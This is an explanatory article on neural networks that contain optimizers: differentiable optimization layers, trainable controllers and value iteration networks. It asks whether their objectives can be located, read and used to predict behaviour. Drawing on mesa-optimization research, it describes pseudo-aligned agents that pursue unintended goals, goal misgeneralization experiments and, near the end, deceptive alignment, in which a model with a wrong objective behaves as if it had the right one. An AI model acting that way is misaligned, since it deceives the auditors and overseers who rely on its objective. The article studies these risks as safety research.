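# Neural networks with built-in optimizers, and whether their objectives can be inspected

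## What it means for a network to contain an optimizer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Most networks turn an input into an output by a fixed series of arithmetic steps. Some also contain an optimizer, an algorithm that compares possible answers by a numerical score and returns the best one it finds. Engineers use such networks to steer robots, plan routes and play board games. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because the score is something like a goal, which people might be able to check before they rely on the system.

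Route planning shows the difference between the two kinds of computation. Suppose a program must pick a driver's way across a city. It could compute the answer directly, taking in the current position and the destination and returning the next turn. Or it could hold an estimated travel time for every road segment, add up the times along possible routes, and return the route with the smallest total:

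$$r^* = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{e \in r} t(e)$$

Here $r$ is a route, $e$ is a road segment on it, and $t(e)$ is the estimated time for that segment. The argmin is the input that gives a function its smallest value. If three routes take 22, 25 and 31 minutes, the minimum is 22 minutes and the argmin is the 22-minute route.

The two programs might return identical routes for a year, then give different ones when a bridge closes. In the minimising program, someone can raise $t$ for the bridge, and the next request will be routed another way. The direct program has no such number to change, so someone has to retrain it. It also tends to be much bigger. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, notes that a directly learned rule for choosing turns typically needs $S$ times as many parameters, where $S$ is the number of places the driver might be, because the right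 turn depends on the destination. On Google's road graph, $S$ is about 200 million.

Different programs can produce the same outputs, so a definition of "optimizer" has to refer to what happens inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition most people in AI safety use. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that function. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the optimizer was the person who designed it, because the cap itself runs no search.

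### Training loss and objective

The travel times in the formula have to come from somewhere. Suppose a network predicts them from the length of a road, its speed limit and past traffic. Engineers train that network by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a number called the training loss. The loss here could be the squared gap between predicted and recorded travel times. The finished system then minimises something else:

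$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta), \qquad r^* = \arg\min_{r} C_{\theta^*}(r)$$

The training loss $L$ scores the weights $\theta$ against records of past trips. The objective $C$ uses the trained weights to score routes for the current trip. Gradient descent usually ends before the network is put into use, while the search over routes runs for every request.

A low training loss doesn't mean the objective is good. A planner could predict travel times perfectly and still choose a route drivers dislike, because they would happily lose two minutes to avoid an unpaved road. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the paper behind Barnes's article, the fastest route by predicted time exactly matched the route drivers took in 39% of cases worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the match to 43%. The Google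 team then reached 50% with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour the rewards that would explain it (a reward is a penalty with the sign flipped). All three planners search for the best-scoring route, but they score routes differently.

### Mesa-optimizers and the red doors

In these planners people decided that there would be a search, and they decided what it would score. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a case where they decide neither. Gradient descent looks for weights that do well on the training loss, and the weights it finds might happen to implement a search of their own. The paper calls such a trained model a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* writes the relation between the two levels like this, with $O_{\text{base}}$ for what training rewards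 and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for what the trained model's own search maximises:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is how the model acts in each situation. Training scores only the policy, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects that score only through the behaviour it produces, so any objective that produces good behaviour in training will score well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the point for current systems, noting that the two functions only have to agree on the training data and that the problem can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including language models.

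The standard illustration is a toy maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so training in those mazes can't distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to a blue door or may competently steer past it to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a model that does the latter pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective matches the intended one on past data but differs from it elsewhere.

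Something close to this happens in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, which suggested they had learned "reach yellow things". But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, although their training runs differed only in random seed. This was apparently because screens make yellow from red and green light, and each agent had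 learned to detect the line mainly through one of those two channels. So neither "yellow" nor "line" quite described what many of these agents had learned to reach.

These experiments show that training can fail to determine which of several targets a competent agent will pursue. They are about behaviour, so they don't show that the agents ran any search, and so don't show that the agents were mesa-optimizers.

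### Search that people write and search that training produces

Designers can build an optimizer into a network. The strong chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind run Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores future moves as a branching tree and searches mostly the promising branches. The programs learn to identify those branches through training.

An optimizer can also arise without anyone writing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that in general people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn." A model could learn to search, and Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect this when tasks vary a lot. Training has to divide its computation among all the situations the model might meet, while a search at run time can use all of its computation on the current one.

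There is now decent evidence that some neural networks, at least small ones, contain optimizers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had given it no planner or explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. They could read the agent's intended box pushes from its internal activity, watch it drop a route that wouldn't work, and change its actions by editing the plan. The planning found in language models so far is more modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter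 model had an internal feature for "accountant" that led it to produce "an" rather than "a". Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead on rhyming couplets.

Learned search may not resemble a textbook algorithm. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research training programme, argues that it is more likely to be a messy stack of heuristics than a separate module. The post compares it to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts built through years of explicit calculation but hardly calculates in that second. The Sokoban agent is some evidence against the strongest form of this prediction, because its method resembles a recognisable two-way search from boxes and targets.

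### Which parts of a planner people write

Even when designers write the search in a planner, they rarely write all the other parts. The planner represents its present **state**, and a **world model** predicts which state would follow from each possible action. An **objective** scores the predicted states, a **search** looks for the actions with the best score, and the planner carries out an **action**.

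A current robot planner makes this concrete. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, control a robot arm by showing the system one photograph of how the scene should look at the end. An encoder, which is a network trained earlier on video, turns each camera image into a latent state: a long list of numbers whose individual entries have no assigned meaning. The planner then solves

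$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \left\| \hat{z}_H(a) - z_g \right\|_1$$

where $a$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $\hat{z}_H(a)$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after those actions, and $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal photograph. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists. The training loss uses the same kind of distance, but it compares the world model's prediction with what the camera recorded next, and gradient descent minimises it over weights. The planner compares the prediction with the goal and minimises over actions.

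Zholus and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to search. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how an earlier planner of the same design does this. The planner draws many random action sequences, keeps the ones that score best, shifts the distribution it draws from towards them, and repeats the process a few times. The robot performs the first action of the resulting sequence, looks again, and replans.

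| Part | Google Maps route planner | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position on the road map: written | Latent state from the encoder: learned |
| World model | Which turns lead to which roads: written | Network of up to 8 billion parameters: learned |
| Objective | Reward for each road segment: learned | Distance to the goal: written formula, learned inputs |
| Search | Shortest-path algorithm: written | Cross-entropy method: written |
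| Action | Follow the best route | Perform the first action, then replan |

Both systems have a built-in optimizer, but their learned parts are in nearly opposite places. The objective can also be learned in robot planners. *VJEPA* (2026) describes one whose cost function is a trained network. Calling an optimizer "built-in" therefore guarantees only that someone wrote the search procedure.

### Locating, reading and predicting

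Whether an objective is inspectable depends on whether an auditor can locate it, read it, and predict from it what the system will do. Locating it means pointing to the place in the system where the score is computed, and reading it means understanding it in human terms. Prediction matters most off-distribution, in situations unlike those seen in training. The red-door agent shows why all three are useful. An auditor who found "reach something red" inside it could foresee the trouble with blue doors before the agent encountered one.

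*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) already distinguished between understanding a whole model, understanding its components, and understanding the algorithm that trained it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that explaining a model part by part requires every input to be interpretable, which is a demanding condition.

RoboJEPA's objective is very easy to locate, since it fits on one line, but it is hard to read. At the lower of the two image resolutions that the team used, the latent state for a single camera view holds about 500,000 numbers. An auditor can say that the planner makes the scene resemble the photograph, but what counts as resemblance depends on the encoder, and nobody wrote that down. The objective in Google's planner is easier to read. Nearly all of the reward model's 360 million parameters belong to particular road segments, so a person can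 look one up, though no one could hold them all in mind. Barnes describes a road in Nottingham that the map data marked as private because of a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, drivers used the road regularly, and the trained model had put a large positive reward on that segment.

Most learned objectives don't come with street names attached. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined reward functions that stood in plain view as separate networks, and found that they often relied on incidental features of the environment. The form matters too. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, found that rewriting a learned reward function as a simpler, equivalent one often made it much easier to understand. Two auditors could therefore face objectives that call for the same behaviour and get different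 answers to the question of reading. (Equivalent objectives also raise the problem of whether training data ever single one out.)

Even a readable objective may be of little use for predicting behaviour, because a search acts on predicted consequences, and those predictions can be mistaken. Zholus and colleagues varied the size of the world model on a real robot while keeping the encoder, goal format and planner settings fixed. With 2 billion parameters or more, the arm kept its gripper closed after grasping an object. With smaller models, it often opened the gripper and dropped the object. In a simulated task with a kitchen appliance in the way, planners with world models below 300 million parameters tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side. An auditor who knew only the objective would have predicted the same behaviour for all of these models.

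People who accept all of this still disagree about whether to build optimizers into networks. Some think doing so makes a system's objective easier to inspect, an idea that goes back to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to hard-code the search and let training supply only the objective. Critics reply that this just moves the difficulty into the learned parts, such as the world model and the latent state. Some researchers think they can read learned search directly, which would make a built-in optimizer unnecessary for finding out what a network is optimizing for.

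## How optimization layers and trainable controllers work

When a network has a built-in optimizer, the learned parts around it still have to be trained. Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the training loss. An ordinary layer is a chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it can be differentiated one step at a time. An argmin layer outputs the solution of an optimization problem, and there is usually no formula for that solution to differentiate.

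In the forward pass of each training step, the network turns an input into an output, and the training loss scores that output. In the backward pass, backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers and computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer's inputs and weights. In its forward pass, an argmin layer takes the numbers that define an optimization problem, runs a solver and returns the solution. Its backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to that solution and must use it to compute the derivatives with respect to the numbers that define the problem.

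### A quadratic program as a layer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, worked this out for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Their layer computes

$$z^\star = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b, \;\; Gz \le h$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers the solver chooses. $Q$ and $q$ define the objective, $A$ and $b$ the equality constraints, and $G$ and $h$ the inequality constraints. A designer can fix any of the six by hand, have it learned in training like other weights, or have earlier layers compute it from the input. $Q$ has to be positive semidefinite, which means the objective never curves downwards in any direction. The solver therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum.

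The solution has to satisfy a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These attach a multiplier to each constraint, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes the solution away from where the objective alone would put it. With $\nu$ for the equality constraints and $\lambda$ for the inequalities, the equations are

$$Qz^\star + q + A^\top \nu^\star + G^\top \lambda^\star = 0, \qquad Az^\star = b, \qquad \lambda_i^\star (Gz^\star - h)_i = 0 \;\text{ for each } i$$

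together with the requirements that $Gz^\star \le h$ and $\lambda^\star \ge 0$. In the first equation the pull of the objective and the pushes of the constraints cancel out. The third allows an inequality to push only if the solution is right up against it.

Now suppose that the problem's parameters change very slightly. The solution and the multipliers have to change too, in whatever way keeps the equations true. Writing $d$ for a small change, this requirement becomes three sets of linear equations:

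$$\begin{aligned} Q\,dz + A^\top d\nu + G^\top d\lambda &= -\left(dq + dQ\,z^\star + dA^\top \nu^\star + dG^\top \lambda^\star\right) \\ A\,dz &= db - dA\,z^\star \\ \lambda_i^\star (G\,dz)_i + (Gz^\star - h)_i\, d\lambda_i &= \lambda_i^\star (dh - dG\,z^\star)_i \;\text{ for each } i \end{aligned}$$

The right-hand sides contain the changes in the parameters, and the coefficients on the left form the KKT matrix. Solving the system gives the change in the solution. This method is called implicit differentiation. The system doesn't include the steps the solver took to find $z^\star$.

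Training needs only the derivatives' combined effect on the loss $\ell$, not each derivative separately. Amos and Kolter therefore solve the transposed system once, with $\partial \ell / \partial z^\star$ on the right-hand side, and get the gradients for all six parameters from the result. Their solver is an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the constraints. By the time it finishes, it has already factorised essentially the same matrix, so the backward pass takes very little extra computation.

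One of their experiments shows that a system's objective may not reveal its whole purpose. They trained a layer on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles with solutions, but didn't give it the rules. The objective was almost trivial, since $Q$ was a small fixed multiple of the identity matrix and $q$ was just the puzzle's given digits. Training had to find the constraints $Az = b$. The layer learned most of the rules within three passes through the data, and did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than a convolutional network, which had memorised its training set. What the layer had learned about rows and columns was in the constraints, so someone auditing only the objective would have missed it.

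Another experiment did produce a learned parameter that people could read. A standard way to clean a noisy signal is to look for a nearby signal with few jumps, which requires a matrix that subtracts neighbouring values. Amos and Kolter trained this matrix from a random start. The result was recognisably a subtraction matrix, mostly zeros with a few adjacent entries of alternating sign, but the layer's test error was 53.3, compared with 16.5 for the handwritten version. Fine-tuning the handwritten matrix reduced the error to 14.4.

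### A worked example

A problem with two unknowns is small enough to solve on paper. Suppose that a network divides one unit of money between two projects. Earlier layers output the amounts $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$ that they would like to spend, and the argmin layer returns the closest division that spends exactly one unit:

$$x^\star = \arg\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_1 - \theta_1)^2 + (x_2 - \theta_2)^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 = 1$$

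In the notation above, $Q$ is the identity matrix and $q = -\theta$. The KKT conditions are

$$x_1 - \theta_1 + \nu = 0, \qquad x_2 - \theta_2 + \nu = 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 1$$

and adding the first two gives $\nu = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)/2$. For $\theta = (0.9, 0.5)$ the requests exceed the budget by 0.4, so $\nu = 0.2$. The layer takes 0.2 from each request and outputs $(0.7, 0.3)$.

For the backward pass, let $\theta$ change a little. The three equations become $dx_1 + d\nu = d\theta_1$, $dx_2 + d\nu = d\theta_2$ and $dx_1 + dx_2 = 0$. Eliminating $d\nu$ leaves

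$$\frac{\partial x^\star}{\partial \theta} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Asking for 0.1 more for the first project therefore gives it 0.05 more and takes 0.05 from the second. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, a survey by Katyal (2024), includes a general formula for equality-constrained problems that gives the same matrix.

Suppose the right answer is an even split, and the training loss is half the output's squared distance from it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is $(0.2, -0.2)$. Multiplying this by the matrix gives the gradient for $\theta$, which is also $(0.2, -0.2)$. One gradient step of size 1 changes $\theta$ to $(0.7, 0.7)$, and the layer then outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$.

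### When the gradient vanishes

If we add the constraint that neither project can receive a negative amount and set $\theta = (1.5, 0.1)$, the output is $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1.2, -0.2)$. The budget and the limit on the second project together determine both numbers, so a small change in $\theta$ doesn't change the output, and all four derivatives are zero. If the right answer is still an even split, the output is badly wrong, but the gradient for $\theta$ is zero, so training can't use this case to correct $\theta$.

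Amos and Kolter proved that their layer is differentiable for all but a negligible set of parameter values, provided that $Q$ curves upwards in every direction and the equality constraints are independent. But the theorem doesn't prevent the derivative from being zero, as it is in the example everywhere beyond the kinks at $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 1$ and $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = -1$, the only points where the layer isn't differentiable.

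*Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy based on how interior-point solvers work. These solvers impose the third KKT condition gradually. They make each multiplier times the remaining distance to its constraint equal a small positive number $\tau$, then shrink $\tau$ towards zero. The method lets the user stop at a chosen $\tau$, which amounts to adding a penalty of $-\tau \log(\text{distance})$ to the objective. This penalty grows without limit as the solution nears the constraint. In the example, $\tau = 0.01$ changes the output from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.978, 0.022)$, and the derivative of $x_1$ with respect to $\theta_1$ from 0 to about 0.044.

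That signal is weak but usable. In exchange, the layer no longer minimises quite the objective that its designer wrote down.

### Beyond quadratic programs

OptNet handles only quadratic programs, and its users have to put their problem into matrix form themselves. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to most convex problems that people write in practice. A problem is convex if its objective is bowl-shaped and any straight line between two allowed points stays within the allowed region, which makes any local minimum a global one.

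The user writes the problem in CVXPY, a Python package for stating optimization problems in nearly ordinary mathematical notation. For instance, the user might ask for the $x \ge 0$ that minimises $\lVert Fx - g \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2$ and declare $F$, $g$ and $\lambda$ as parameters for the network to supply. A set of grammatical rules, which the paper calls disciplined parametrized programming, guarantees that the problem is convex and that the software can convert it to a standard form known as a cone program:

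$$\text{minimise } c^\top \tilde{x} \quad \text{subject to} \quad b - A\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{K}$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is a convex cone, a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The layer has three stages. One map converts the parameters into $A$, $b$ and $c$, a solver finds $\tilde{x}$, and another map extracts the original unknowns from $\tilde{x}$. The rules make both maps affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), so their derivatives are fixed matrices that the software computes once. Only the solver stage needs implicit differentiation. At a kink, where the derivative doesn't exist, the linear system may have no unique solution, and the software returns a least-squares solution, an approach Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic.

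Implicit differentiation doesn't require convexity. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look et al., 2020) treats the solver as a black box for any smooth, unconstrained objective, and computes the gradient from the objective's curvature at the point the solver returns. But a non-convex objective can have several local minima, and the gradient describes only the one the solver found. Someone who knows the objective exactly may still not know which minimum the layer will output.

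### Trainable controllers

The same mathematics can train a controller, which has to choose a whole sequence of actions. Model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in robotics, plans a short way ahead and replans after every action, as RoboJEPA does. Amos, Jimenez and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, turned it into a network layer. At each moment the layer solves

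$$\min_{x_{1:T},\,u_{1:T}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_\theta(x_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_t, u_t), \;\; x_1 = x_{\text{init}}, \;\; \underline{u} \le u_t \le \overline{u}$$

The states are $x_t$ and the actions are $u_t$. The cost $C_\theta$ is the objective, which might penalise distance from a goal and large motor forces. The dynamics $f_\theta$ are the world model. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps the controller plans ahead.

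This is again easy to do by hand with one step and one action. Suppose a cart starts at 0 with its goal at 1, the action $u$ moves it by $u$, and the controller minimizes $(u - 1)^2 + r u^2$, where $r$ sets the penalty on effort. The best action is $u = 1/(1+r)$, so $r = 1$ gives 0.5, and the derivative of the action with respect to $r$ is then $-0.25$. If the training data contain an expert who moved by 0.4, gradient descent will raise $r$ to 1.5. If the motor's limit were 0.3, the controller would choose 0.3 whether $r$ was 1 or 1.5, and the data would provide no information about $r$.

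Real controllers have longer horizons and nonlinear dynamics, so they need an iterative method. If the cost is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, the problem is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which a recursion solves exactly. Otherwise, the controller starts from a guessed plan, approximates the cost as quadratic and the dynamics as linear near that plan, and solves the resulting LQR problem. It repeats these steps around each new plan until it reaches a fixed point, which is a plan that the steps leave unchanged.

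The backward pass then solves one more LQR problem, however many rounds the forward pass took. This problem keeps the quadratic part of the final cost approximation but replaces the linear part with the derivative of the training loss with respect to the plan. It sets the starting state and the constant terms in the dynamics to zero, and holds at zero any action that had reached its limit. Its solution gives the gradients for the cost and the dynamics.

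All of this assumes that the forward pass reached a fixed point. The controller may stop too early, or there may be no fixed point, which Amos, Jimenez and colleagues say is often the case when a neural network supplies the dynamics. In either case, the extra LQR solve will usually give wrong gradients. This limitation is awkward because a neural network is the natural choice of world model when nobody can write down the physics.

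Frey and colleagues found that gradients can also be wrong at a fixed point, because a linear approximation to the dynamics can find the right plan and still misrepresent how the plan would change. For example, suppose an action $u$ leads to the state $u^2$, and the controller minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 - g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ for a goal of $g = 1$. The best positive action is about 0.71, and it changes at a rate of 0.71 with respect to $g$. If we replace $u^2$ with its tangent at the solution, the best action is still 0.71, but the rate drops to 0.47 because the tangent has no curvature. In a larger control problem with 50 time steps, they describe the derivatives from a common linear approximation as "completely off". They recommend solving the problem with whatever approximation works best, then computing the gradients separately with exact curvature.

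Amos, Jimenez and colleagues argue that a user can extract the cost and the dynamics of such a controller and analyse them separately. This was fairly easy in their imitation experiments, because the learned parameters were physical quantities such as a pendulum's mass and length, along with a goal state and weights on the distance to it. (Whether such experiments recover the expert's true cost is a separate problem.) In *TurboMPC*, Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller whose cost is much less transparent, because a small neural network computes the cost weights from the current state. An auditor could print the weights for any state, but would have to understand the network to know how they change with the state.

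### Value iteration networks

When the states are separate places, such as squares on a map, a network can plan with value iteration. This classic algorithm computes how good each state is by repeatedly looking one step ahead:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

$R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, in a corridor where entering the last square earns 1 and ends the walk, all values start at zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the square next to the goal has value 1 after one round, the square before it has 0.9 after two, and the one before that has 0.81 after three. The values spread back from the goal one square per round, and an agent that always moves to the higher value will reach the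 goal.

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that on a grid each round consists of two operations that image-recognition networks already use. The weighted sum over neighbouring squares is a convolution, which applies the same small table of weights at every position. Choosing the best action is a maximum over channels. So they built the algorithm into a network as $K$ rounds of convolution and maximum, and trained it with ordinary backpropagation. A layer before these rounds turns a picture of the map into rewards. A final layer uses the values near the agent to compute the probability of each action, so the agent may not take the action with the highest planned value.

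The planner helped most on large maps. On new maps with randomly placed obstacles, the network with the planner reached the goal 99.6% of the time on 8-by-8 maps and 97% of the time on 28-by-28 maps. A convolutional network without a planner fell from 97.9% to 74.2%. Tamar and colleagues also trained a version on overhead photographs of Mars, without labels showing which slopes were too steep. It succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a planner whose obstacle detector was trained on the true slopes.

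When Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned rewards for a grid map, the values looked sensible, with strongly negative rewards on obstacles, a strongly positive reward at the goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere. But *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that a convolution makes the movement probabilities the same at every position, so the planner can't represent a wall that blocks movement in one place only. Tamar and colleagues observed that the network compensated by shaping the reward. The planner therefore treats a wall as a place the agent can enter, but with a large negative reward. Someone who read the reward map as a list of preferences would mistake some of the facts about where the agent can go for preferences.

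### Unrolling and implicit differentiation

Value iteration networks get their gradients by unrolling, which means treating each step of the algorithm as another layer and backpropagating through all of them. Unrolling is simple and needs no fixed point, but it requires storing every intermediate result, and the backward pass takes longer with more steps. Amos and Kolter note that the solver's steps for enforcing constraints can also be hard to differentiate. Implicit differentiation needs only the final answer, so the solver can take any number of steps, but the answer has to be an actual solution.

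The two methods give the same derivative if the solver converges, but they can differ if it stops early. Suppose a solver minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$ over $x$ by starting at 0 and covering half the remaining distance to $\theta$ at each step. After three steps it has reached $0.875\,\theta$. Unrolling gives a derivative of 0.875, which is correct for those three steps, while the implicit formula gives 1, the derivative of the exact minimum $x = \theta$.

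Stopping the solver early also affects what an auditor can learn from the objective, whichever method supplies the gradient. If training rewards an output of 1 and the solver always takes three steps, $\theta$ will end up at about 1.14. An auditor who finds the objective and reads off its minimum will predict 1.14, but the system will output 1. If an engineer later lets the solver run for longer, the output will drift towards 1.14. Because the objective was trained with a fixed number of steps, the auditor needs to know both to predict the output. An auditor of a value iteration network likewise needs to know $K$, since a goal more than $K$ squares away has no effect on the values where the agent stands.

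### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

The mathematics of these layers has changed little since 2019, but the solvers have become much faster. Neural networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), while the original CVXPY layers computed their derivatives on the CPU and copied data back and forth. Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025), in *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, moved the derivatives to the GPU for cone programs with a quadratic objective. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) also keeps the solver ready between calls instead of converting the problem again each time. It solved a quadratic program of size 5,000 in 26 milliseconds, compared with 3.55 seconds for CVXPY layers. In 2017, Amos and Kolter had put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables.

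In *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) avoid the large KKT matrix. They solve the problem once, then add a small multiple $\delta$ of the training loss to the objective, hold the active constraints fixed, and solve again. The shift in the solution gives the gradient. In the money example, the derivative of the loss was $(0.2, -0.2)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the second solve returns $(0.68, 0.32)$ instead of $(0.7, 0.3)$. Subtracting the second solution from the first and dividing by $\delta$ gives $(0.2, -0.2)$, the same gradient as before. The method works with any solver, including commercial ones not designed for training networks. Its main guarantee assumes that it correctly identifies which constraints are active. The gradient is generally approximate, with an error that shrinks as $\delta$ does.

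Newer controllers can handle more realistic constraints. The 2018 controller handled limits on actions but not on states, so a designer could express "stay on the track" only as a penalty in the cost function. The solver by Frey and colleagues accepts general constraints on both, as does *TurboMPC*, which runs entirely on a GPU. TurboMPC's forward pass solves a series of quadratic approximations. Its backward pass treats the active constraints as equations and solves one linear system, much as OptNet does. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues used TurboMPC to race a full-size car, with plans of more than 8,000 time steps.

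### What people write and what training supplies

| Design | Written by hand | Usually learned | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet layer | Quadratic form of the problem, solver | Any of $Q, q, A, b, G, h$ | KKT equations |
| CVXPY layer | Objective and constraints as formulas, solver | Parameters in those formulas | KKT equations of the cone program |
| Differentiable MPC | Form of the cost, horizon, action limits, solver | Cost parameters, dynamics, or both | One more LQR solve |
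| Value iteration network | Value iteration, number of rounds, layout of the states | Reward map, movement weights, final action layer | Unrolling |

In all of these designs, the designer can choose which parts to write by hand and which to train. Tamar and colleagues also built a value iteration network that searched for pages on a website. They wrote its movement rules by hand from the site's known categories and trained only the other parts. Similarly, a designer who wants a readable controller can write down the physics and the form of the cost, and train only a few weights.

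Even the handwritten parts can work slightly differently from how they appear. During training, a controller will sometimes face a state from which no plan satisfies all its constraints, and a solver that fails there produces no gradient. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues therefore let the user add slack variables, which allow the plan to violate a constraint in return for a penalty. In their drone simulations, slack could help the solver converge more often, but it led to larger violations. With slack switched on, a line of code that appears to forbid flying through an obstacle only penalizes it, so an auditor would need to know the size of the penalty.

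## The case that a built-in optimizer makes the objective inspectable

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* contains only two paragraphs on the idea that built-in optimizers could make AI systems safer. Hubinger and colleagues worried that networks might learn to search for something nobody chose. As one possible remedy, they suggested that designers write the search themselves, so that the trained part "provides only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm".

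### Why write the search by hand

A built-in search may make a second, learned search less useful. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining answers. Suppose a task needs an answer in the top millionth of all candidates, which takes about 20 bits. If training supplies 5 bits in advance for each situation, the network has to supply the other 15 when it runs, and a network that has learned to search will have a clear advantage. If a built-in search supplies 12 of those 15 bits, the rest of the network has to supply only 3.

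Hubinger and colleagues claim only that a built-in search might reduce the benefit of a learned one. The argument also depends on diminishing returns. If every additional bit of search lowered the training loss by the same amount, a learned search would be just as worthwhile with the built-in one as without it.

As the red-door example showed, a wrong objective can do just as well in training as the right one. They argue that with a hand-written search, designers can write the objective themselves or train a network to predict the reward and give its predictions to the search. Training doesn't reward that network for an inaccurate prediction that happens to lead to a good action.

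Elsewhere, the paper describes a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns its reward when the lamp is on. An agent that values button presses and one that values lamplight will behave identically, so training on behaviour can't distinguish them. But a network that has to predict the reward at each moment will make large errors if it expects the reward at the press, because the reward only comes with the light.

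The reward model could still learn "ten seconds after a press" instead of "when the lamp is on", because the two always coincide in training. The planner would then keep pressing the button after the bulb had burnt out. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model of the reward "will still be underdetermined off-distribution", so the approach doesn't guarantee a good objective by itself.

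### Transparency via architecture

When the paper appeared as a series of forum posts, a reader asked how hard-coding the search would help if the danger lies in the objective. Someone replied that the main benefit is easier access to the objective. A programmer who wrote the search knows where it gets its scores, and can train the objective towards a chosen goal or constrain its form. If the search is learned, the programmer must first find which weights of an enormous recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) represent the objective. The person who replied assumed that each part learns what it is supposed to learn and that no other search develops alongside the built-in one, and conceded that the objective might still be very wrong on inputs unlike the training data.

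David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, later surveyed networks with built-in optimizers and called the general idea "transparency via architecture". He listed it alongside transparency via inspection (examining a trained network) and adversarial training (training on situations chosen to expose bad behaviour). He hoped hard-coded optimization would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one.

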